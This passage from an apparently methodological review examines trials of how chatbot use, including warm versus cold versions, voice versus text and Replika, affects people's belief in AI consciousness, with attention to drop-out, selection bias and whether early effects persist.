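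Adjusting for time spent can also bias the comparison between voice and text. People assigned the most expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and text users for 4.4. Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference and found that the voice users were less dependent. But six minutes a day was typical for a voice user, while a text user who spent that long was keener than most of the text group. The adjustment therefore compares keen text users with typical voice users, who might be less dependent for that reason alone. Comparing everyone assigned to each condition, without adjusting for time, would avoid this problem.

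Participants' own choices had less influence on the results of the UK trial. Kirk and colleagues fixed the length and number of the conversations and allowed at most one missed session a week. 79% of participants missed none. They also compared participants by the version they had been assigned. Participants could still use other chatbots in their own time, but this should have been about equally common in the warm and cold groups at the start. If the warm versions then led people to use other companions more, that increase would be part of the warm versions' effect.

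#### People who left

Drop-out can also reintroduce selection bias. In the UK trial, 91% of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reached the end, and Kirk and colleagues found no difference in drop-out between the groups.

The people who dropped out of the warm groups could still have differed from those who dropped out of the cold groups. But for this to explain the whole 4.9-point effect, the roughly 9% who left the warm groups would have had to rate AI consciousness about 56 points lower than those who stayed, with no such gap in the cold groups. Most of those who stayed already thought AI was not conscious, so there was hardly room on the scale for ratings that much lower.

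Guingrich and Graziano's trial was more vulnerable to dropout because it was smaller, lost 15% of its participants, and analysed only those who finished. Of the 28 who left, 25 did so before the day-14 survey, but 16 had completed at least the day-7 survey. It should therefore be possible to check whether the Replika users who left had seen less of a mind in it than those who stayed, though with so few people only a very large difference would be detectable.

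Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. This suggests that voluntary users quickly become an unusual group. People who anthropomorphised Replika more had also reported more benefit to their relationships, which would be a reason to keep using it. If those 14 were mainly people who thought it had a mind, a survey of continuing users would find that belief far more often than the trial did.

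### Do early changes last?

None of these trials measured belief in AI consciousness in a way that shows how it changed from week to week. Kirk and colleagues asked some related questions every week, but the answers moved in different directions.

Participants rated the model on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". Those who used a warm version rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" (95% interval 11.7 to 17.3), although the average user still saw it as more of a tool. The difference in ratings was present after the first week and did not change significantly afterwards.

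Participants' feeling that the model understood them, or was aware of what they were thinking and feeling, fell by 1.7 points a week, or about 5 points between the first week and the fourth. It fell faster with warm versions. These questions are close to asking whether the model has a mind, so the decline is some evidence that familiarity can make a chatbot seem less aware. But participants may have meant that the replies had become repetitive, or their ratings may have fallen because they were tired of the study.

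Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the same period. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model. Participants could therefore become more attached to a chatbot while feeling less understood by it, and attachment does not measure belief that the chatbot is sentient.

Earlier studies also found changes in different directions. In a three-week study by Croes and Antheunis, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku. They liked it less over time and did not think of it as a friend at the end. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 28 new Replika users over 12 weeks and found that relationships with it developed gradually. Croes and Antheunis assigned people to a chatbot, while Skjuve and colleagues followed people who had chosen one, so selection may again explain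 the difference.

The sizes of the effects again suggest that the effects of repeated contact do not simply add up. Suffering ratings rose by 5.6 points during the short game in which an AI pleaded with players, and the difference between warm and cold models after about 20 conversations was 4.9 points. The measures and comparisons differ, but if each conversation had added even one lasting point to the effect of warmth, the difference between the models would have been about 20 points. The single-session UK trial also suggests this, because it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 3 points a month later and so would probably have detected a lasting effect of 5 points.

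Using a companion chatbot for months or years could still raise belief more than four weeks of use did. If belief kept rising by 4.9 points every four weeks, it would take about six months to produce the 31.5-point gap in the 2024 US survey between the heaviest companion chatbot users and people who had never used one. But participants' view of the model as a friend settled within a week, which gives little reason to expect belief to keep rising that steadily, and nobody asked the UK participants again after they had said goodbye.
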